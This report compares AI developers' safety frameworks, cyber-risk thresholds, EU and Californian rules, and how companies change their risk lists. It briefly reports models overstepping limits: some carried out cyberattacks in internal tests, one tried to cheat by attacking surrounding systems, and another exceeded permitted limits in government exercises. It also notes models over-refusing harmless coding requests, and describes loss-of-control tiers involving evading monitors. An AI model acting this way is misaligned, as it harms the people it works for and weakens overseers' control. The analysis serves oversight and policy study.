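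The restriction on this class of model lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests, and gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small vetted group. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing such a model publicly. Anthropic may well have made enough progress in that time, but outsiders could not check because it had not published a standard for the safeguards in the RSP.

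The safeguards have since become more elaborate. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups, from prohibited to benign, to decide whether to allow, monitor or block each one. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security professionals in October. Anthropic's general models block most cyber work, and the company says it is still trying to make them refuse fewer harmless coding requests. Anthropic thus adopted the tiered access it had once promised to consider, but only after removing that promise from the RSP.

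Project Glasswing also provided evidence on whether defenders would benefit enough to outweigh the danger. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was inviting about 150 more organizations to join. That averages about 200 flaws per initial partner, and people still have to verify and repair them. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Defenders have benefited, but the benefit seems to come more slowly than the ability to find flaws.

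SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that models tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents that included one in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The RSP covers the worst cases of this kind under misaligned AI systems, but it has no equivalent category for people who use a model to carry out cyberattacks.

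That second danger helped prompt the pause Anthropic announced on 30 November. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the company had paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

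News reports differ on what Anthropic delayed by six weeks. Johnson reports that it was the release, whereas ABC News reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that it was training. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a more precise account, in which Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. Anthropic probably delayed both, with the six weeks referring to training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's actions as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalize over time.

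### Astra and the duty to halt

OpenAI defined its Critical threshold for cybersecurity more than a year before it needed the definition. A model reaches the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. If a model reaches it, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

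On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and it told the public the next day. It introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the weights. It paused only the activities that did not yet meet these controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training.

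Whether this satisfied the framework depends partly on what a developer must do when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Under version 2.2 of its RSP, Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was below it. Under the same rule, OpenAI's duty to halt would have begun on 6 August. OpenAI instead treated the result as a reason for precautions and more testing.

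The word "specified" is also vague, because a company can specify a safeguard by describing it before anyone has built it. OpenAI met the condition on 7 August, on a generous reading, when it listed its new controls. On a stricter reading, that list did not explain what would be adequate at the Critical level, so all development of Astra should have stopped until OpenAI published a fuller account on 1 September. The stricter reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since a duty to halt has little effect if a company can meet it by writing a list overnight.

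OpenAI's two-week training pause after the Hugging Face incident covered part of Astra's training, but the company attributes the pause to the incident, not to the Critical finding. It held back one large run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety requirements in place. Four days later, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. By then, it considered the safeguards good enough for release.

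The evidence for the rating was fairly strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

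OpenAI then had to protect against both malicious users and the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added other safeguards, such as classifiers, closer monitoring across conversations and stricter refusals for accounts it considered risky. It first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defenders.

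OpenAI tested the conduct of Sol and Astra by giving them very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. However, Astra sometimes went beyond the permitted limits in the British AI Security Institute's exercises. OpenAI also uses monitors that can stop a task while it is running.

### What a listing adds

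Judging by Anthropic's description, Mythos Preview might have met OpenAI's definition of Critical four months before Astra did. However, nobody rated it on that scale, and the requirement to succeed against "many" hardened systems is demanding. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, but it restricted release more tightly than OpenAI did. It kept Mythos Preview from the public altogether, while OpenAI released Astra within a month of rating it Critical and limited only its most advanced cyber functions.

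OpenAI's listing of cybersecurity had its main effect earlier. OpenAI had treated a model as High in cybersecurity since February, which required safeguards at each launch, and it strengthened them every time. By August it had several months of experience with them. Anthropic wrote in April that it still had to make progress on such safeguards before it could release a model like Mythos Preview. A lower threshold in the RSP might have made that work urgent sooner.

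The listing also held OpenAI to a definition it had published before it knew Astra's results. OpenAI had to grade the model and judge its safeguards before release. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's conduct in August with the duty to halt and argue that it fell short. They cannot do the same for Anthropic's release of Fable 5, because the RSP contained no rule on cyber misuse.

But the listing did not produce a complete stop, and OpenAI's broadest pause followed an accident. At both companies, the decision to hold work back depended largely on the judgement of the people in charge. Amodei writes that control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic was willing in April and again in November, though its own policy did not require it. Future leaders under more commercial pressure might decide differently.

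Anthropic could turn its current practice into a requirement with little new work, since it already has the access tiers and the classifiers. It would need to state in the RSP what level of hacking ability rules out general release, and what evidence about its safeguards would allow general release again.

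## Categories that European and Californian rules require

Anthropic could leave hacking out of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI could drop persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, because both documents are voluntary. Two laws now require developers to address certain risks even if their own frameworks omit them. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

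### The four risks in the EU Code

The AI Act requires these developers, which it calls providers, to assess and reduce "systemic risk", broadly meaning large-scale harm that arises from the special capabilities of the most advanced models. It leaves the method open, and independent experts supplied one in a code of practice in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every provider following the safety chapter must assess:

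- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN): the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons easier to build or more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include self-replication, self-improvement and deception.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
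- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting.

Together, these four categories cover nearly everything the companies had dropped, demoted or left out. Manipulation covers much of what OpenAI's old persuasion category did. CBRN includes the nuclear and radiological weapons that OpenAI demoted. The four also include cyber offence, which has never had a threshold in Anthropic's policy. Autonomous replication is included only as one possible cause of losing control.

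The Code also defines manipulation more broadly than Google does. Google's threshold concerns manipulation of people who talk with the model, whereas the Code would also cover a group that used a model only to write leaflets for millions of voters.

Samwald and colleagues' list differs from OpenAI's partly because they treat speed and permanence differently. OpenAI tracks a harm only if it is instantaneous or irremediable. The Code includes those two features among six that strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic, but a risk can qualify without either. It must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A slow, reversible influence campaign could meet all three requirements.

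Under the Code, a risk goes on the list first and the provider must then find a way to measure it, whereas OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can measure it. The suggested methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which is one answer to OpenAI's point that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that in addition to the four risks, providers must look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The Code's examples include public mental health, so a provider should at least consider whether a model as flattering as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o poses a systemic risk, though it may decide that the model does not.

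The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. That chapter applies only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risk, so it has little effect on most of the smaller signatories.

Meta declined to sign the EU Code of Practice, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines in return for signing. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means.

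### What a signatory must do for each risk

A signatory has to develop scenarios for harmful manipulation. One could be the election campaign imagined earlier, in which a small group uses a model to hold 2.5 million conversations with voters. The signatory gathers evidence that does not depend on its own model, such as published persuasion experiments and records of past influence operations. Then it tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected abilities. It uses the evidence and test results to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A rough grade such as "unlikely, high impact" is enough.

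The signatory next compares the model with the risk tiers, or levels of capability, that the signatory has defined in its framework. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must still be below at least one of them. Samwald and colleagues let a provider use another standard if tiers are unsuitable, but only for risks outside the four.

The framework must also describe the safeguards needed at each tier, explain why the tiers keep the risk acceptable, and estimate when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

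The signatory may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. If not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model. Before release, the signatory sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

The signatory must continue monitoring the model after release. Unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, the signatory must also give independent evaluators free access to several versions, including the one with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators could use that version to measure how persuasive the model is when it does not refuse, information that OpenAI stopped publishing in 2025.

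These duties are demanding, but the provider still decides where to set the tiers and how much risk is acceptable. The Code therefore constrains which risks a provider examines much more than how strictly it treats them.

### SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The duty to publish a framework falls on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

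- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This list does not include manipulation, but theft covers some of it because the definition includes "theft by false pretense", or obtaining property by lying. The table applies the definition to four cases.

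| Case | Does it fall within the definition? |
|---|---|
| A small group uses a model to swing a national election | No. People direct the campaign, and winning votes is not one of the listed crimes |
| Criminals closely supervise a model that cons people out of $2 billion | Probably not, because the model has human oversight |
| A model runs the same fraud without supervision | Yes, if the thefts count as a single incident |
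| A chatbot's flattery contributes to 60 suicides over a year | Probably not. The deaths are separate, and flattery is not a listed act |

The third case depends on a phrase the statute does not define. A $2 billion fraud that took $3,000 from each victim would involve more than 660,000 victims, and a court could treat it as one scheme or as hundreds of thousands of separate thefts.

Hacking, too, counts under the second item only if the model acts without oversight. An attack on a power grid would not count if a skilled criminal guided the model through each step, although it would clearly be cyber offence under the EU Code.

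SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and reviews them before deployment. The developer must then comply with what it published. The law does not prescribe the thresholds or specify when a developer must withhold a model, so the fewer commitments a developer makes in its framework, the fewer it is legally bound to keep.

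### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, serves as both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code. The AI Office is entitled to see the full EU framework, which may contain more than the summary.

The document covers all four of the Code's risks and has tables with three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. For cyber offence and CBRN, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds. The highest CBRN tiers are about biological and chemical threats. OpenAI repeats its earlier reasons for not fully testing models for nuclear and radiological risks and promises more research, so these risks are included again under the heading "CBRN" but have no threshold.

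In OpenAI's loss-of-control table, a Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably escape detection, even by a monitor that reads its reasoning. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. One example of a Tier 3 ability is acquiring resources and expanding "against active countermeasures". This is close to a threshold for real-world replication, which no company has written, although OpenAI does not mention copying. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement.

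OpenAI's section on harmful manipulation contains no table or risk tier, although it states that "this risk tier" may change substantially. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and estimates the likelihood and severity of harm only for the other three risks. It argues that influence operations and similar dangers are best handled by monitoring after release, not by testing models beforehand.

Monitoring can catch some campaigns, but it starts after a model is released, so it cannot inform the decision to release it. The Code also requires testing before release.

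On the public evidence, OpenAI falls short of the Code because it has no measurable tier for manipulation, describes no test of models before release, and does not estimate the risk. The confidential framework might fill these gaps. If it does, the public summary is misleading about the company's practice, since it describes the whole approach as early-stage.

OpenAI also uses a much lower bar for harm here than in the Preparedness Framework.

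| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Thousands killed or gravely injured | More than 50 killed |
| Economic harm | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
| Must it be a single incident? | No | Yes |

The older bar is at least 200 times higher than the new one in dollar terms. If each copy stole $1,000 a day, the self-copying fraudster described earlier would need about 550,000 copies to steal $200 billion in a year, but only about 2,700 to steal $1 billion. Mass fraud could therefore far more realistically reach the new bar than the old one, again provided that the thefts count as one incident.

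OpenAI's new bar is higher than California's in one respect, because it mentions only deaths, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An attack on hospitals that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 would meet SB 53's threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference may matter little in practice, because OpenAI presents its figures as examples of severe harm and the statute applies whatever figures OpenAI uses.

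OpenAI did not lower its capability thresholds to match the new, lower bar for damage. A model in Tier 1, the lowest tier for cyber offence, may already give "material technical assistance" to active attacks that use known methods. If that assistance contributed to an attack causing $2 billion in damage, the harm would exceed the new bar even though the model was still in Tier 1.

### Compliance at Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

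Anthropic had already separated its legal duties from its voluntary policy. When it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control as risk categories. By 23 July 2026, the list on its transparency page also included harmful manipulation. SB 53 does not require that category, so the EU Code is the more likely reason for adding it.

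The compliance framework is now broader than the Responsible Scaling Policy. It covers hacking, manipulation, and nuclear and radiological weapons, none of which has a threshold in the current policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, goes further in other areas, such as automated research.

Google has kept a single framework document. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary, a member of GovAI tentatively welcomes this and considers the separate frameworks at OpenAI and Anthropic unnecessary. With one document, the same manipulation category helps Google meet the Code and triggers a safety case before release. However, Google has not published a number for the category's threshold, so the threshold may not be "measurable" in the Code's sense unless Google has given the AI Office more detail.

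OpenAI says it keeps two documents because the Preparedness Framework goes beyond current law and uses its own definitions. That is a fair reason, since a company may want to revise its research goals faster than its legal commitments. But the division also lets a company put its more ambitious promises in a document that is harder to enforce. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes under that law, and a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework or the Responsible Scaling Policy probably falls outside this duty. Developers still must not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

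Microsoft provides the clearest record of rules changing a company's list of risk categories. It published its framework in February 2025 and a year later added harmful manipulation and loss of control to its "tracked high-risk capabilities", which already included CBRN weapons, offensive cyberoperations and advanced autonomy. The change log describes the revision as an update after the completion of the EU Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, another law on advanced AI. It mentions no new finding about what models can do.

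Microsoft's three original tracked capabilities each have a table of low, medium, high and critical levels, but the two new ones do not. For both, Microsoft says it is researching how to evaluate models before deployment and what level of risk to accept. Its rules require staff to use the thresholds to score each model on every tracked capability, but they cannot do this for the two new ones, which have no thresholds.

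Microsoft's early screening has a similar gap, because none of its tests measures persuasion. The tests cover general abilities, including reasoning, planning and software engineering, and Microsoft uses them to decide which models need a deeper assessment. It intends to screen for the tracked capabilities more directly as methods improve. Like OpenAI, Microsoft relies on a ban on manipulative uses of its services, because it thinks persuasion risks often depend on how someone deploys a model.

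The table shows which of the Code's risks have capability levels in the published frameworks of these three companies.

| Risk in the EU Code | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Three tiers, mainly for biological and chemical threats | Four levels | A critical and a lower level |
| Cyber offence | Three tiers | Four levels | One critical level |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | None, but four levels for advanced autonomy | A lower level for stealth and two critical levels for AI research |
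| Harmful manipulation | None | None | One critical level, exploratory |

### Whether the rules keep a risk on the list

Anthropic argued for California's SB 53 in its December announcement. It said the law turns voluntary practices into legal duties, so companies cannot abandon them "quietly" as models improve or competition intensifies.

Later events partly support this. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked list and had not made it a Research Category, but a year later it had to write a section on manipulation. Anthropic and Microsoft also added manipulation. A signatory cannot drop any of the four risks by deciding that the risk fails the company's own criteria, as OpenAI did with persuasion. A company could leave the Code, but it would then have to comply with the AI Act in some other way.

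The requirement to cover manipulation comes almost entirely from European rules. A developer could remove the category from its Californian framework and still cover everything in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, except perhaps fraud by a model acting without human oversight. Loss of control and CBRN weapons are harder to drop because both sets of rules include them.

The opposing argument is that a legal requirement to list a risk produces a heading with little content under it. OpenAI's and Microsoft's documents are good evidence for this. Neither document specifies an ability to manipulate people that would stop a release, so by this report's test for a tracked category, neither company tracks the risk. A heading may even do some harm if readers assume from it that someone has tested for the danger.

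Such a gap does not prove that a company is acting in bad faith. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, published in August 2025 to help developers follow the Code, has sample tiers for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but only a note to define a measurable tier for harmful manipulation. METR also left nuclear and radiological weapons out of its CBRN tier, reasoning that AI could not overcome the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material and that a dirty bomb would probably kill relatively few people.

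A measurable tier is easier to write than to justify. A company could draw the line at a model that shifts opinions twice as far as trained campaigners do in a controlled experiment, with at least half of the effect remaining after a month. The Code also requires the company to justify the line, but nobody knows whether a model that persuasive would endanger an election, so any number chosen today would be partly arbitrary.

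That excuse is weaker now than it was in August 2025. Google published its manipulation threshold in September 2025 and has since tested a model on more than 10,000 people. OpenAI ran its own study of 3,800 people in 2024. A company can set a provisional threshold, explain its weaknesses and revise it later, as OpenAI has done with its exploratory tiers for loss of control.

The rules have had the most effect where companies already had tests. For biology and hacking, OpenAI could copy its existing thresholds into a document that has legal force. For manipulation, the rules have so far only put the category on the list and entitled a regulator to ask what work supports the listing. This is still more outside oversight than the Research Categories get, because OpenAI alone decides whether its research on those is adequate.

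### Guidance and enforcement in 2026

The AI Office will largely determine whether the gaps close. It discussed the safety chapter with signatories on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Officials explained how data on the use of a released model can help a provider assess systemic risk. This partly supports OpenAI's emphasis on monitoring, but the officials presented such data as a complement to testing before release, not a replacement.

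The AI Office also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. It said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains such a clause. This advice suggests that the AI Office would expect OpenAI to justify each use, even though the clause is in the voluntary document.

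The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The missing manipulation tiers are an obvious early test of that power, because the Code is unusually clear on this point and the documents are public. If the AI Office accepted monitoring alone, other signatories would have little reason to build expensive experiments like Google's. If it insisted on a tier, OpenAI would have to decide again how persuasive a model may become, something it stopped stating publicly in April 2025.

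California's attorney general enforces SB 53, with civil penalties of up to $1 million according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that has to publish a framework. A large developer would probably worry more about the publicity of a case than about the fine.

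## Who approves a change to the list, and what they must publish

Suppose staff at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each propose to stop tracking chemical weapons, which all three frameworks now cover. OpenAI's chief executive could approve the change alone, though the board could reverse it. Anthropic's board would have to approve the change before it took effect. Google does not say who would decide. None of the three companies would have to show evidence to an outsider beforehand.

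### The procedure at OpenAI

A proposal to change OpenAI's list would normally go first to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which reviews any change to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it or order a different course.

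The SAG is a weak check on a chief executive who has already decided. Leadership appoints its members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can also act without the SAG, so that the group cannot "filibuster" a decision. This power makes sense when a new danger calls for a quick response, but OpenAI has a separate fast-track procedure for emergencies and does not limit the power to them.

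The board has more power, but the framework doesn't require the committee to see a change to the list before it takes effect. If the committee overlooked the removal of chemical weapons, staff could stop testing for that risk before anyone with the power to object noticed.

OpenAI also promises to review the framework at least once a year. Version 2 dates from April 2025, so OpenAI should have completed at least one review by April 2026. It doesn't have to publish the result, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone considered restoring persuasion as a tracked category or promoting autonomous replication to one. The company was preparing another version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Unless OpenAI changes the procedure first, that version will go through the same steps.

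### The procedure at Google

Google also reviews its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or that the company isn't following it. Staff assess both points, drawing "as necessary" on research, test results and information from other companies. Google may then change its risk domains or capability levels, and the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version and the assessment.

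Google doesn't name these bodies or explain whether their review amounts to approval. The proposal on chemical weapons might go to a board of directors, a safety committee or a group of lawyers. In April 2026, Google added a single paragraph on its governance structure to the framework. It describes legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't name a committee or post, so an outsider who disagreed with a removal would not know whom to hold responsible.

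Google connects changes to evidence more closely than OpenAI does, because an assessment comes before the update, but Google doesn't promise to publish that assessment.

### The procedure at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors. This is the strongest formal check among the three companies because the chief executive needs the board's agreement in advance.

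The Trust is consulted but has no veto, so it could not block the removal of a whole risk category. It has more power over individual decisions. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model largely by arguing that its rivals' models pose similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report, so the Trust could block it. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

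The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and approves decisions about models, so one of the two people who can propose removing an inconvenient threshold is also responsible for applying it. This makes the board's approval more important.

### What the companies publish

The table includes OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework because its rules on changes differ from those in the Preparedness Framework.

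| Document | Who proposes a change | Who decides | What the company promises to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not specified | Chief executive or delegate, normally after a SAG recommendation | Nothing specific about changes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | SAG, executive leadership or any of five senior officers | Not specified; the legal department oversees the process | Material changes and their justifications, within 30 days |
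| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Not specified | Unnamed governance bodies review the new version | Nothing specific about changes |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, in consultation with the Trust | The new version by its effective date, with a record of differences |

All three companies have published change logs, though the quality varies. OpenAI's log for version 2 has twelve entries, several of which include reasons. For example, OpenAI said it removed the "low" and "medium" grades because they had no operational role in its work. The longer notes on persuasion and nuclear weapons give arguments but no test results.

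Anthropic's log goes back to 2023, and in some entries the company is candid, as when it explains why it gave up its replication threshold. The entry for the complete rewrite of February 2026 is two sentences long, and one of them refers readers to a summary elsewhere. GovAI found no explanation in the new policy for the removal of nuclear and radiological risks, and suggested that Anthropic might now think they are unlikely to end in catastrophe. By contrast, five months later Anthropic used a full paragraph to explain which employees could read unredacted Risk Reports.

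Google's log covers only the changes in version 3.1 and gives no reason for most of them, although the framework itself explains some. Readers have to compare the first two versions to find out what happened to the autonomy domain.

None of the three companies promises in its framework to publish a marked-up copy showing every altered sentence. A company can produce one in minutes, and it would make an unannounced removal much easier to notice. The marked-up copy would not explain the removal, so readers would still need the log.

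### Evidence and outside review before a removal

None of the frameworks requires evidence or outside review before a company removes a category. OpenAI's staff must write a Capabilities Report before each frontier release, but the company can remove a category without writing a comparable document. Removing a category ends such reports on that risk for every later model.

OpenAI's five criteria constrain its leadership somewhat. As worded, a capability that creates a risk meeting all five belongs on the tracked list, so to drop chemical weapons, leadership would have to conclude that they fail at least one. But leadership need not publish that conclusion, and it could change the criteria through the same procedure. OpenAI consults academics, industry bodies and the US government on which risks to track, but only "where appropriate", and the SAG may seek independent opinions but doesn't have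 to.

Outsiders therefore usually comment after the decision. When OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, Fortune reported that the changes divided safety experts and that several praised the company for releasing the document voluntarily. Publication made that debate possible, but only after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list of risk categories.

Anthropic arranges two kinds of outside review, but neither has to happen before it removes a risk category. In one, a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could find that the board had failed to approve a change, but would not judge whether the change was wise.

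Outside reviewers of Risk Reports have more room to criticize the list. Anthropic must explain in each report how it chose the threats it assesses, and a reviewer who thought chemical weapons belonged among them could say so publicly. However, an outside review is required only if the Trust requests it, or if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold, which may make required reviews more common.

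Anthropic will try not to weaken a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of safety goals that accompanies the policy, simply because the company cannot meet it. The policy has no such rule for risk thresholds. Anthropic could add one, and require the board to record what other reason justifies a proposed removal.

### What the legal rules add

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code of Practice requires a change log that explains how and why the provider updated its framework. Providers must also give the AI Office access to the unredacted update within five business days of confirming it.

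OpenAI has written these duties into its Frontier Governance Framework. The legal department determines which updates are necessary, and material ones go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". The section is headed "Update and approval process" but doesn't specify who gives the approval.

Whether these rules cover a change to a tracked list depends on where the company keeps the list. Google has one framework, so a material change to its risk domains probably requires a published justification. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their voluntary lists separate from the documents they wrote to comply with SB 53, so the 30-day rule probably doesn't apply to those lists.

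SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026 and removed nuclear and radiological weapons. But the law probably did not require Anthropic to publish a justification, because the company had moved its legal commitments to a separate compliance framework two months earlier. That framework still covered those weapons, which limits the harm from removing them from the voluntary policy.

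OpenAI could similarly drop chemical weapons from the Preparedness Framework while keeping them in its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework. It would still have to assess the risk, but it would no longer have to halt development at the Critical threshold, because the matching tier in the legal document doesn't require a halt.

The legal and voluntary frameworks may not be fully separate. OpenAI says the two documents "together" set out its practices, and the legal framework refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary one for details of who approves a deployment. A regulator could argue that a change to that appendix also changes the legal framework. This would be harder to argue for the list of Tracked Categories, which the legal framework doesn't incorporate in this way.

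Even where the duty applies, the company only has to give a justification, not proof. The company initially decides whether a change is material, and the single sentence OpenAI wrote about persuasion and its criteria might have been enough. But the rules do prevent a company from saying nothing, so Google would now have trouble dropping a domain the way it dropped autonomy in 2025, when only a new version number in the log marked the change.

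### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

Who maintains a list can matter as much as the formal procedure for changing it. OpenAI's 2023 Beta framework made the Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the document and recommending necessary changes in regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Version 2 makes the SAG responsible for overseeing the framework's design, in partnership with the leader of the safety organization.

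In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team. According to The Next Web's account of that report, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI called the change streamlining before a stock market listing. The Next Web concluded that no single team now had the whole picture.

On 18 August, OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and pointed to its research leaders for the three Tracked Categories, who report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and acknowledged it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

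Both accounts describe senior staff who are each responsible for particular risks, but they disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists above or around them. CTech quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Brockman confirms that OpenAI reorganized the work, but he does not make clear whether the team still exists.

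Brockman's argument has some merit. A safety researcher who works beside the people training a model may learn of a new ability weeks before a separate team would. But specialists are less well placed to decide what belongs on the list. The person responsible for biology can argue for better biology tests, but there may be nobody in a similar post to argue for including nuclear weapons or persuasion. Jain or the SAG could consider the whole list, if either has the time and staff.

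In May 2026, OpenAI listed the "Head of Preparedness" among the seven officers who could propose changes to its Frontier Governance Framework. The reorganization may also have eliminated that post along with the team. If so, the other six could still propose changes, but the list would have lost the officer whose job most clearly covered all the risks.

### How far the frameworks bind

The sharpest academic criticism is in the 2025 paper whose title states that OpenAI's framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation". The researchers counted the risks that the framework leaves out and sorted its provisions by whether they require, encourage or merely allow an action. They concluded that the framework allows the chief executive to release models with very dangerous capabilities. Formally, the text supports this conclusion, because leadership makes every final decision, "including accepting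 any residual risks", and the board can intervene but does not have to.

GovAI made a similar criticism of Anthropic. The company's original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers had taken the promise to pause as binding, and GovAI faulted the company for failing to correct them. GovAI also observed that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

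The usual argument for letting companies revise early frameworks easily is that nobody yet knows how to write a good one. GovAI accepts much of this. It doesn't expect current frameworks to remain fit for purpose, and it would rather a company honestly change a commitment than break it. It also reports Anthropic's argument that strict rules can backfire, because staff have a reason to find that a model hasn't crossed a threshold if declaring that it has would trigger enormous costs.

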